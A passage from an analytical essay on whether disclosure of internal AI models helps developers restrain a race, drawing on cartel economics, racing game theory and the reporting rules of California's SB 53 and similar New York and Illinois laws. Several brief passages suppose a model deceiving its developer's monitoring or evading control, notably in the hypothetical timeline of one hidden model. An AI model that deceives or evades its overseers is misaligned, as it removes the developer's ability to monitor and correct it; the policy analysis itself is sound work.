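Partial control over the report is also harmful, especially when only racing developers use it to hide findings. Suppose an honest report would show racing half the time, but a racing developer keeps four out of five such findings out of the text, for instance by choosing what to test. This cuts q from 0.5 to 0.1. If p stays at 0.05, restraint becomes impossible. If developers that are holding back hide the same share of their false alarms, p falls to 0.01 and a δ of 0.93 is enough for restraint.

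Some cartels largely solved the problem of relying on members' own reports. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes a global cartel formed in the early 1990s by five producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed. Each company had a sales quota, and neither prices nor sales were public. Every month the companies sent their sales figures to an employee of one member, Ajinomoto, who compiled them for quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from companies that had sold less. A similar cartel in citric acid also had Swiss auditors check the figures.

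Companies in the lysine and citric acid cartels could save money by underreporting, and some did. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons of lysine from the cartel's auditors. Still, the lysine cartel largely worked, and members of the citric acid cartel kept very close to their planned output. Members of a third cartel, in carbonless paper, also exchanged figures, which the European Commission later checked against their real sales and found accurate.

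Harrington and Skrzypacz explain this with a model that combines two incentives. Each firm pays the others an amount z for every unit it reports selling. If there are n firms, taking a sale from the others costs a firm z in payments and the z/(n − 1) it would otherwise have received. This makes undercutting less attractive, but it also gives the firm a reason to underreport. The cartel therefore becomes more likely to break down when the total of all reported sales is low. Leaving out one unit saves z, so honesty pays if

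δ × (increase in the chance of breakdown) × (value lost in a breakdown) ≥ z.

As in Green and Porter's model, the cartel sometimes collapses after a bad month in which everyone told the truth. If bad months were common, these collapses would destroy too much profit for the scheme to be worthwhile. In a simple version of the model with n firms, where total demand is equally likely to take any value between a minimum and a maximum, the maximum must be less than n/(n − 2) times the minimum. For five firms, the number in both the lysine and citric acid cartels, the limit is 1.67 times the minimum. Harrington and Skrzypacz think this condition is realistic for commodities, whose demand seldom changes much without warning.

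Lysine producers knew roughly how much lysine the world would buy, so they had reason for suspicion if reported sales added up to much less. AI developers have no comparable total for checking their rivals' reports, because nobody knows how much progress five AI companies should make in a quarter. If all five report slow progress, research may have been difficult, or one of them may be hiding a model. The developers also have no system of payments that makes a company with a large lead compensate the others.

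The cartels and the AI developers share one difficulty, which is proving that a report is complete. A lysine producer could prove a sale by showing the invoice, but it could not prove that it had made no others. Similarly, an AI company can show a regulator the model it reports, but it can't easily show that it has no stronger one.

### When governments published prices

The Danish market for ready-mixed concrete provides a test of how rivals respond when accurate information about them suddenly becomes public. Producers published list prices but gave confidential discounts, which averaged 25 to 31 percent for the grades and period the data cover. In October 1993 the competition authority decided to collect invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 production sites in three regions, and to publish them by firm about once a quarter. It hoped building contractors would use the figures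 to bargain prices down.

Instead, average prices for the two grades rose by 19 percent between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9 percent. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, checked the obvious alternative explanations. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. A capacity shortage was unlikely, because plants had used only about 41 percent of their capacity in 1987, when output was more than 50 percent higher than in 1994. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and cement became cheaper. Albaek and colleagues conclude that publication probably let the producers compete less intensely, because they could no longer keep discounts secret.

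The regional pattern supports this explanation. Prices rose most and converged across firms around Aarhus, where the sampled plants made up almost the whole local market. They rose much less in Copenhagen, where the authority had sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much anyway. The evidence is limited because the published series begins only in January 1994 and there is no separate control group. But the authority itself gave up on the policy and stopped publishing in 1996.

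The figures were typically three months old when published, which was evidently recent enough. The authority took them from invoices it had collected, so the firms had little room to influence them.

The evidence from petrol prices is more mixed. From 2012, Chilean stations had to post their prices on a government website. The rule took effect at different times in different places, so *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) could compare stations already covered with those not yet covered. Disclosure raised margins by 9 percent on average. The increase was smallest in areas where drivers searched most actively for cheap petrol, and in some of those areas margins fell.

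Germany has required fuel stations to report price changes in real time since August 2013, and the competition authority passes the data on to consumer apps. *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels* (Horvath) compares margins at 6,834 German stations before and after the change, using a difference-in-differences design to subtract the trend in a comparison group. Margins fell by 1 to 2 cents per litre. Not every estimate for Germany agrees, but *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025) also finds lower prices there. It finds that transparency rules had no notable effect in France and cancelled out an earlier fall in prices in Austria.

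Germany has since also changed when stations may raise their prices. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, an early evaluation from 2026, finds that this cut daily price cycles from eight to one and made prices easier to compare. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents per litre, while diesel margins did not change significantly.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because both rivals and customers read published prices. Cutting prices is less worthwhile if rivals can quickly spot the cut and match it, but more worthwhile if customers can easily find the cheapest seller. Luco models both effects by varying the share of informed consumers and the time rivals need to notice a price cut. The effect on rivals was stronger on average in Chile, while the effect on customers seems to have been stronger in Germany.

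The Danish concrete case is a closer parallel to reports on internal AI models than the petrol case is. Nobody outside the company can buy an internal model, so the reports would have no readers quite like the drivers who use an app to compare petrol prices. Concrete discounts were also hidden, as internal models are, whereas petrol stations display their prices on the roadside. But investors and prospective employees would read a public report too, and they might reward the company that turned out to be ahead. That would discourage restraint, much as bargain hunters discourage high prices.

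### Cartels that chose to know less

Better information doesn't always help rivals restrain each other, and several cartels chose to share less than they could. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention a graphite cartel whose members passed around a calculator, each secretly entering its own sales, so that they saw only the total. Cartels in plasterboard, copper tubes and plastics gave their figures to an intermediary that returned only aggregates. These cartels were plainly illegal, so they weren't withholding figures to look lawful.

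Sugaya and Wolitzky explain that information also helps a firm choose when to cheat. In their model, each firm has a home market where its costs are lowest, and under the cartel each firm stays out of the others' markets. A firm notices at once if a rival enters its home market, and it can set its own price without knowing about conditions elsewhere. More detailed information about rivals therefore doesn't help enforce the agreement, but a firm can learn from it which foreign markets are booming, and so where cheating would be most profitable. Under these assumptions, firms must be at least as patient to sustain the cartel with better information as with worse, and under slightly stronger assumptions they must be strictly more patient.

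Sugaya and Wolitzky's result does not contradict Kandori's, because the firms' information in their model is private and each firm can act on all of it. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that firms detect entry perfectly. When Sugaya and Wolitzky relax this assumption in an example, an intermediate amount of information can be best. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner's *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* describes a related practice in a real bidding ring. When the ring was worried about defection, it kept the winning bid secret from the designated losers, so they could not be sure of undercutting it.

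The assumption that makes privacy harmless for the cartel fails for AI developers, because their main difficulty is noticing that a rival has started racing. They therefore need information for monitoring far more than the graphite producers did. A notice that a rival has begun using a model above a set capability level would help a developer detect racing, but a full account of where that rival's research has stalled would help less with detection and more with judging when a sudden sprint would be worthwhile.

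A regulator that receives full reports could share only part of what it learns with rival developers. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an intermediary that observes demand or costs and decides what to tell competing firms. To maximize the firms' joint profit, it reveals the exact level up to a threshold, and above that reveals only that the level is higher. In the case of demand, this hides exactly how profitable undercutting would be when demand is highest. The result shows that partial disclosure can sustain restraint better than full disclosure. It is only suggestive for AI, because the intermediary in the model wants the firms to collude and reports on the market rather than on the firms' conduct.

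### How far prices resemble the pace of AI development

The Danish concrete producers began by competing, giving each other's customers secret discounts, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model begin with restraint. Within a year of publication, the producers had moved to higher and more uniform prices, with no known agreement. This suggests that new visibility can sometimes shift rivals from competition to restraint by itself.

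They had an easier task, though. Every producer gained from higher prices, and any of them could see from the published figures what the others were charging. A price is also a single number that can be checked against an invoice, whereas the pace of AI development has no agreed unit, and a report on it consists largely of the company's own judgments about which tests matter and what the results mean. Those judgments raise p when they are clumsy and lower q when they are self-serving.

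A concrete producer that discovered a rival's discount could match it on the next contract, so the rival gained only the profit from sales it had already made, not a lasting lead. Unlike an internal model, a secret discount also makes competitors lose orders right away, so they have some evidence of it even without a report.

Cartels and AI developers differ most in whom a false alarm harms. When a cartel mistakes a weak month for cheating and starts a price war, its members lose profits and their customers get cheaper goods. A false alarm between AI developers would start a period of racing that puts everyone at risk, including people with no stake in either company. An error rate that a cartel could tolerate might therefore be too high for a reporting rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, even if the developers were willing to accept it.

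## When seeing a rival more clearly makes the race worse

Faster and more accurate reports can sometimes weaken restraint. If developers doubt that a rival would ever stop, faster reports can tempt each to keep racing until the other stops. A report showing that two developers are nearly tied can also lead both to cut corners on safety.

### Stopping before the rival knows

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each develop at full speed until they stop permanently. (In their model behind L*, the longest delay at which pacing survives, a paused firm can resume at any time.) The hazard comes from development, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and both keep earning from what they have already built.

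If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, then in every equilibrium both have stopped by the time the hazard has risen to equal the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit. This is because, from that point on, a firm whose rival has stopped wants to stop too, and each firm knows that if it stops then, the other will see this and follow.

Now suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay with mean 1/ω (a higher ω means faster news). Until the news arrives, the firm cannot tell whether its rival has stopped or is still racing. Fudenberg and Koh compare two payoffs. The race value, R, is what a firm gets if both race forever. The stop value, S(ω), is what a firm gets if it stops now and its rival keeps racing. Once the rival learns of the stop, it chooses the time to stop that is best for itself.

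With the same exponential profits as in the model behind L*, and a constant hazard λ greater than α, these values per unit of current profit are

R = 1/(r + λ − α + β)

S(ω) = (r + ω)/[r(r + λ + β + ω)].

After a firm stops, it loses profit to its rival's progress at rate β and still faces the hazard until the rival notices and stops too. From then on, the firm keeps its remaining profit forever. If the rival never learns that the firm has stopped, the firm gets only S(0) = 1/(r + λ + β), which is less than R because it gave up its own growth without getting the rival to stop.

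The two values are equal when

ω = rα/(λ − α + β).

When news is slower than this threshold, endless racing is an equilibrium because neither firm gains by stopping alone, and disaster is eventually certain. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop, so slow news makes the worst outcome possible but not inevitable. When news is faster than the threshold, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium of this constant-hazard case.

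In Fudenberg and Koh's example, r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The threshold is then 1/15, or an average delay of 15 units of time. A race lasts one unit on average before disaster, so at that delay the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving first. A firm would still stop at any shorter delay, because a safe future is worth 10 and racing only 1.18. These values make stopping unusually attractive. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the threshold delay falls to 7 units.

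Even when news is fast enough, each firm would rather stop second, because the firm that stops second ends up slightly ahead. This advantage is worth about (α + β)/(rω) when news is fast. Each unit of time in which both firms keep racing costs about (λ − α + β)/r. A firm therefore gains nothing by holding out for longer than about

(α + β)/[ω(λ − α + β)],

which is 1/ω with the example's numbers. Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this. If news is fast enough, and under a condition on how profits and hazard behave late in the race, the firms overshoot the perfect-visibility limit by an average of order 1/ω at most. Halving an already short delay thus roughly halves the guaranteed maximum. The guarantee starts late, though. In the example it applies only when ω is above 18, or about 275 times the threshold, so it covers only very fast reporting.

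### Doubting that the rival would ever stop

The analysis so far assumes each firm knows that the other is willing to stop if it sees its rival stop. Many people in AI doubt this about their competitors, particularly foreign ones. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a US official who ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Fudenberg and Koh represent this doubt by supposing that each firm is willing to stop with probability θ, which measures trust, and otherwise races forever whatever happens.

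Two willing firms can end the race in different ways. One of them can stop first and hope that the other follows. It gets S(ω) if its rival is willing and S(0) if it is not, so going first beats endless racing when

θS(ω) + (1 − θ)S(0) ≥ R.

Faster news raises S(ω), so it encourages a firm to go first.

Alternatively, both firms can stop at the same moment because each expects the other to. A firm then gets 1/r if its rival is willing, since both are safe at once, and S(0) if it is not. But the firm can also race on and stop only when it has proof that its rival has stopped. Against a willing rival, waiting for proof yields

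W(ω) = (r + ω)/[r(r + λ − α + ω)],

which is less than 1/r because the firm's own racing keeps the hazard alive until the proof arrives. Against a rival that never stops, waiting yields R instead of the lower S(0). Stopping together is therefore an equilibrium when

θ[1/r − W(ω)] ≥ (1 − θ)[R − S(0)].

The left-hand side is the expected loss from demanding proof from a rival that was going to stop anyway. The right-hand side is the expected loss avoided by demanding proof from a rival that was never going to stop. Faster news reduces the loss from demanding proof, which shrinks the left-hand side and encourages waiting.

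These conditions divide trust into three zones, as long as news does not arrive so fast that going first requires less trust than stopping together. At low trust, neither way of stopping works, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At medium trust, the firms can stop together immediately, but endless racing is also an equilibrium because neither would go first. At high trust, going first is worthwhile if the rival is likely enough to hold out. Two willing firms may then still race forever, but the probability of this has an upper limit that falls with the square of the odds θ/(1 − θ).

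Fudenberg and Koh point out that faster news can move a pair of firms from medium to low trust and only later to high trust, even though θ stays the same. The table shows this for odds of 0.09, or about an 8 percent chance that the rival is willing. The values are per unit of current profit and follow from their formulas and example.

| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
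|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 | Stop together, or race forever |
| 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 1.18 | Only race forever |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | One can stop first and the other follow |

When the average delay is 4, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped will probably meet disaster first, so it does better to stop if it expects its rival to stop too. When the delay falls to 1.25, proof would come soon enough that waiting is worth more than stopping. Both firms therefore wait, so neither stops and the proof never comes. Stopping first is still worth less than racing at this delay, and it becomes slightly better than racing forever only when the delay falls to 0.5.

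Average delays between 0.56 and 2.3 are harmful. A rule that cut the delay from 4 to 1.25 would remove the only equilibrium in which these firms stop. Shortening the delay further only partly restores stopping. At a delay of 0.5, two willing firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 90 percent. With instant news the limit is still 30 percent, and the firms avoid this risk completely only if one acts as leader and the other as follower.

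In this example, the effect occurs only in a narrow range of trust, about 7 to 12 percent. Above that range, going first becomes worthwhile before stopping together breaks down. Below about 5 percent, news can never arrive fast enough. The figures are this low because the firms in the example have so much to lose by racing. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the harmful range becomes about 34 to 42 percent, which seems a more plausible level of trust between companies. Nobody knows whether real developers fall inside such a range, so this is a reason to be careful with modest improvements in speed, though they may not backfire.

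Developers seem to be waiting for each other to slow down. Axios reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said no lab could slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos that January that it would be very hard to enforce an agreement for both sides to slow down, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

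Real developers can resume after a pause, whereas a firm in the model that stops cannot restart. This makes news of a real pause less informative, since a competitor that learned of OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach could not conclude that OpenAI had given up the race. It also makes pausing first less risky, because a developer whose rival never stops could resume and lose only the progress it missed while paused.

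Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends a strategy of this kind between countries. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Fudenberg and Koh do not model reversible stops in *Racing to Ruin*, noting only that threats to resume could support stopping earlier as well as racing for longer. In their later model, from which L* comes, firms can resume, and the threat of renewed racing can give them a reason to pace.

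### Learning that a rival is close

Rivals who read a report on an internal model also learn how capable its developer is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, study how such knowledge affects safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

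A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. A larger μ means capability matters more, relative to cutting corners, in determining who wins.

| Probability of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
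|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These figures come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. The column in which no team knows anything matters least here, because a developer knows roughly how good its own models are. A disclosure rule would move developers from the middle column towards the last.

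In the top row, letting teams know each other's capability raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks, so the winner has taken risks only if every team is weak. When teams know each other's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. Both situations become rarer as μ grows, but the chance that the second team is close behind falls more slowly than the chance that every team is weak.

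In the middle row, however, where losing matters less and cutting corners gives a bigger advantage, the race is safer when teams know each other's capability. With five teams, this knowledge makes almost no difference, but the three extra teams raise the risk a great deal.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states developing a military technology. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

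exp(mk₁)/[exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The number m sets how strongly a lead in k affects who wins. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows without limit the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 in k wins about 65 percent of the time, and a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 percent of the time.

A leader that knows its rival's capability chooses a lower safety level in a close race and a higher one in a distant race. These effects are easiest to calculate when m is very large. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the leader's capability is 1.2. If each side knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 1.2/(1 + 0.9) = 0.63, however strong its rival is. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the gap between the two capabilities divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

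| | Rival's capability | Risk if capabilities are private | Risk if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | 1.1 | 37% | 89% |
| Distant race | 0.2 | 37% | 0% |

In the close race, the gap is 0.1 and the leader's safety level is only 0.11, because a more careful leader would lose to a rival willing to skip precautions. In the distant race, the gap is 1.0, so the leader can take every precaution and still win. Whether a disclosure rule helps or harms on average depends on which kind of race is more common and how strongly the two sides react.

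When luck matters more, the harm from public information in close races shrinks faster than its benefit in distant ones. A small lead no longer guarantees victory, so two closely matched states that know about each other have much less reason to cut corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical illustration, public information is safer when m is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. An earlier version of the work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presents this as a correction to Armstrong and colleagues and says their warning about public information applies only to highly decisive races.

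Even then, openness need not add much risk. In the same example (enmity 0.9, μ = 1.44), Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49.5 percent with either private or public information when m is infinite. A wider spread of capabilities, as in the top row of their results, makes public information clearly worse.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give Cold War examples, which only partly support the theory. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated how many intercontinental missiles they had, and the US Air Force concluded that the United States was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about capabilities might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the buildup came after it knew it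 was ahead. Their example of a close race fits the theory better. The Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had given its own satellite programme low priority, launched one within four months.

It is unclear how decisive the race between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and its developers can predict their progress, as is true of much of the scaling of AI models. But several companies sell models of similar quality, and being a month ahead has not let any of them take the whole market. That could change if a company came close to automating AI research, because a small lead might then grow into a permanent one. Outsiders would then have the most reason to ask for exact capabilities, but publishing them would also be more dangerous.

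Anthropic's Model 2 is about a month ahead of the earlier Mythos 5, by thezvi's reading. If it led competitors by the same margin, the race would count as close, and in these race models, learning that would make both sides less careful. But the teams in the models choose their safety level only once and cannot respond to a rival's choice. The models therefore capture a downside of knowing a rival's capability but leave out the main benefit, deterrence.

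### How people react to a rival's unsafe choice

In the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants can respond to each other over many rounds. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The preregistered tests found no effect of attitudes to risk, or of raising the maximum setback risk from 60 to 90 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. In their fullest regression, an opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round raises the odds of an unsafe choice by about 84 percent (a coefficient of 0.61) for a participant who had just chosen safely and whose position in the race was average. If such a participant would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time, they would do so about 65 percent of the time.

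The effect is weaker in the preregistered model, which Fernández Domingos and Han designed to test attitudes to risk. The coefficient there is 0.28, just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.057). They also warn against reading the associations as causal, since each choice depends on everything both players did earlier in the game.

The evidence in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* is less consistent than the title suggests. After both players had chosen safely, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing unsafely by about a third. But when a player had just chosen unsafely and their opponent safely, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players further ahead more likely to choose unsafely again.

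All participants could always see their opponent's last choice, accumulated risk, payoff and progress, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would have been safer if they had seen less. In Friedman and Oprea's prisoner's dilemma experiment, seeing each other's moves sooner made players cooperate much more, but those players had no capabilities to reveal. A direct test would show some pairs only each other's choices and other pairs only each other's positions.

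The experiment does suggest that visible misconduct spreads. Trigger strategies rely on that reaction to deter misconduct, but if the deterrent fails, visibility helps one company's bad decision spread to all the others.

### Reporting conduct without reporting capability

The models in which visibility looks useful mostly involve different information from those in which it looks dangerous. In the trigger strategies and in *Racing to Ruin*, a developer learns about its rival's conduct, either how fast it is going or whether it has stopped. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, a developer learns how capable its rival is. Reporting rules can treat these two kinds of information differently.

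Conduct includes the safeguards a developer applied before using a model internally, whether it completed a required review, and whether it paused a training run as it had said it would. A competitor can respond to any of these without knowing the model's test scores. A close competitor that sees exact scores may mainly learn how little extra risk it would need to take to get ahead.

Information about conduct can't be fully separated from information about capabilities. Two capability reports three months apart show how fast a developer is moving, and speed alone can mislead, because a trailing developer may be going at full speed only to catch up. Someone therefore has to see the capabilities to judge the conduct. A regulator or an embedded evaluator could do this and publish only its conclusion, such as whether a developer had kept to its stated pace. The cartels that gave their sales figures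 to an intermediary and got back only totals limited information in a similar way.

METR discouraged comparisons of the companies' capabilities in its pilot report. This made the report less useful for measuring a rival's lead, but it may also have avoided starting a close race. METR also discouraged comparisons on safety, which would have been more useful for mutual restraint.

A notice that a developer has begun using a model above a set capability level reveals both what the developer is doing and how capable its model is. A rival far below that level learns that it is well behind, but one about to reach it learns that the race is close, which is more dangerous if small leads are decisive. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting only a few widely spaced levels, so that rivals learn little about the exact gap from a notice.

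A developer may be willing to stop but wait for proof that its rival has stopped. A regulator could privately ask each developer to commit to stopping if the other does, then announce both stops together once both have committed, so that neither has to go first. Each developer would still have to trust the regulator to detect a rival that promised to stop but kept working on a model in secret.

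## What California, New York and Illinois require

A regulator could tell competitors how a developer behaves without revealing exactly how capable its models are. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to give the state some of the information it would need to do this, but rivals see almost none of it. California's governor signed the first of these laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on September 29, 2025. New York and Illinois copied most of its structure. Until their laws take effect on January 1, 2027, SB 53 is the only one of the three in force.

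### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The law places the most duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

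The computing threshold can cover unreleased models because it applies whether or not the company sells the model. But because of the revenue threshold, a well-funded company that sells nothing could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and use it internally without having to send the state regular reports on that use. Covered developers could then be unable to monitor this competitor.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered.

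### What developers have to publish

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

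Three of the framework's ten required topics directly concern unreleased models. The developer must describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company, how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Competitors can read these descriptions, which cover general procedures and don't have to mention any particular model.

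The transparency report covers a particular model, but it is due only when the developer deploys that model. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, so internal use does not count, and neither does giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model. Giving customers or partners limited access probably does count, as when Anthropic gave its cybersecurity partners access to Mythos Preview.

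The report gives the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to say when internal use began. Competitors know that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks because Anthropic gave the start date in its system card, though SB 53 did not require it to disclose that date. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they generally have to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

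SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that falsely claimed to have slowed down would break this rule only if the claim also misled people about catastrophic risk or the framework.

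The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation for a false statement, a missing report or a breach of its own framework. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the revenue threshold, so it is unlikely to deter a developer that expects a hidden lead to be worth much more.

### What goes only to the state

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. It does not have to name a model, give the date its internal use began or describe how much the model speeds up research, all of which a competitor would want to know.

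Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and death or bodily injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

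Both the internal-use summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff who need to know may see the summaries. The office or the attorney general may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The provision that allows this does not mention the summaries.

According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to California's bill removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and made summaries of those assessments confidential. The amendments also limited some incident categories to incidents that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

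From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 does not require the report to include anything from the internal-use summaries.

| Channel in California | Content | Recipient | Delay | Can a rival see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Procedures for managing catastrophic risk | Public | Up to 30 days after a material change | Yes |
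| Transparency report | Uses, restrictions and risk summaries for one model | Public | Due by release, however long internal use lasted | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Internal-use summary | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Three months, or the developer's own schedule | No |
| Incident report | Date, short description, and whether internal use was involved | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Only within anonymized totals |
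| Urgent notice | An incident that poses imminent danger | An appropriate authority | 24 hours from discovery | Not under this law |
| Annual report | Anonymized totals of incidents | Legislature and governor | Up to a year after review | Probably, since such reports are usually public |

### The path of one hidden model

A large developer could file its quarterly summary on March 31, 2027, and on April 1 begin using a much stronger model to write code and run experiments, without having to disclose anything that day. Its framework may require a review first, in which case skipping the review would be a violation, but the review's result would stay inside the company. If the developer loosens its framework to allow the new use, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which might give competitors a hint.

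Suppose the model deceives the company's monitoring system, seriously enough to count as a critical safety incident, and staff discover this on May 10. The developer has to tell the state by May 25. Competitors can learn of the incident only from the annual report due on January 1, 2028, more than seven months later, and only as part of a total. A company that had reported no incidents would learn from the total that another company had, but not which company or which model was involved.

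The next internal-use summary is due on June 30, 90 days after the model went into use. If the developer has assessed the risks of that use by then, the state receives a summary of the assessment, but competitors receive nothing. If the developer releases the model on October 1, competitors can read a transparency report that day, 183 days after internal use began. If it never releases the model, no transparency report is due.

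Even the state may learn of a model late if the company releases it quickly. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it, while quarterly filings are about 91 days apart. If a company started using a similar model at a random point in the quarter, the chance that a filing date would fall within those 42 days would be 42/91, or about 46 percent. The state would therefore be slightly more likely to learn of the model first from the public announcement.

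### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the final amendments to the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the state's House had passed the bill 110 to 0.

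The New York and Illinois laws use California's computing and revenue thresholds and its definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and deployment. Competitors therefore can't see any more about a model used only internally under these laws than under California's.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
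| Who decides on a schedule other than quarterly? | Developer | Developer, with the office's agreement | Developer, with the agency's agreement |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First annual report | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

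The 72-hour period starts when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred. In the example, the developer would therefore have to report the May 10 discovery to New York and Illinois by May 13, twelve days before California's deadline. The earlier deadline helps officials respond to an emergency, but competitors would still have to wait for an annual report.

New York's regulator has more freedom to share information and may send other government bodies internal-use summaries as well as incident reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. More states would then know about an unreleased model, but its developer's rivals would not.

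The RAISE Act exempts the summaries from public records requests, but the exemption cites section 1421, while the duty to file them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, since the law also provides for confidential submission, but someone requesting the records could challenge the exemption.

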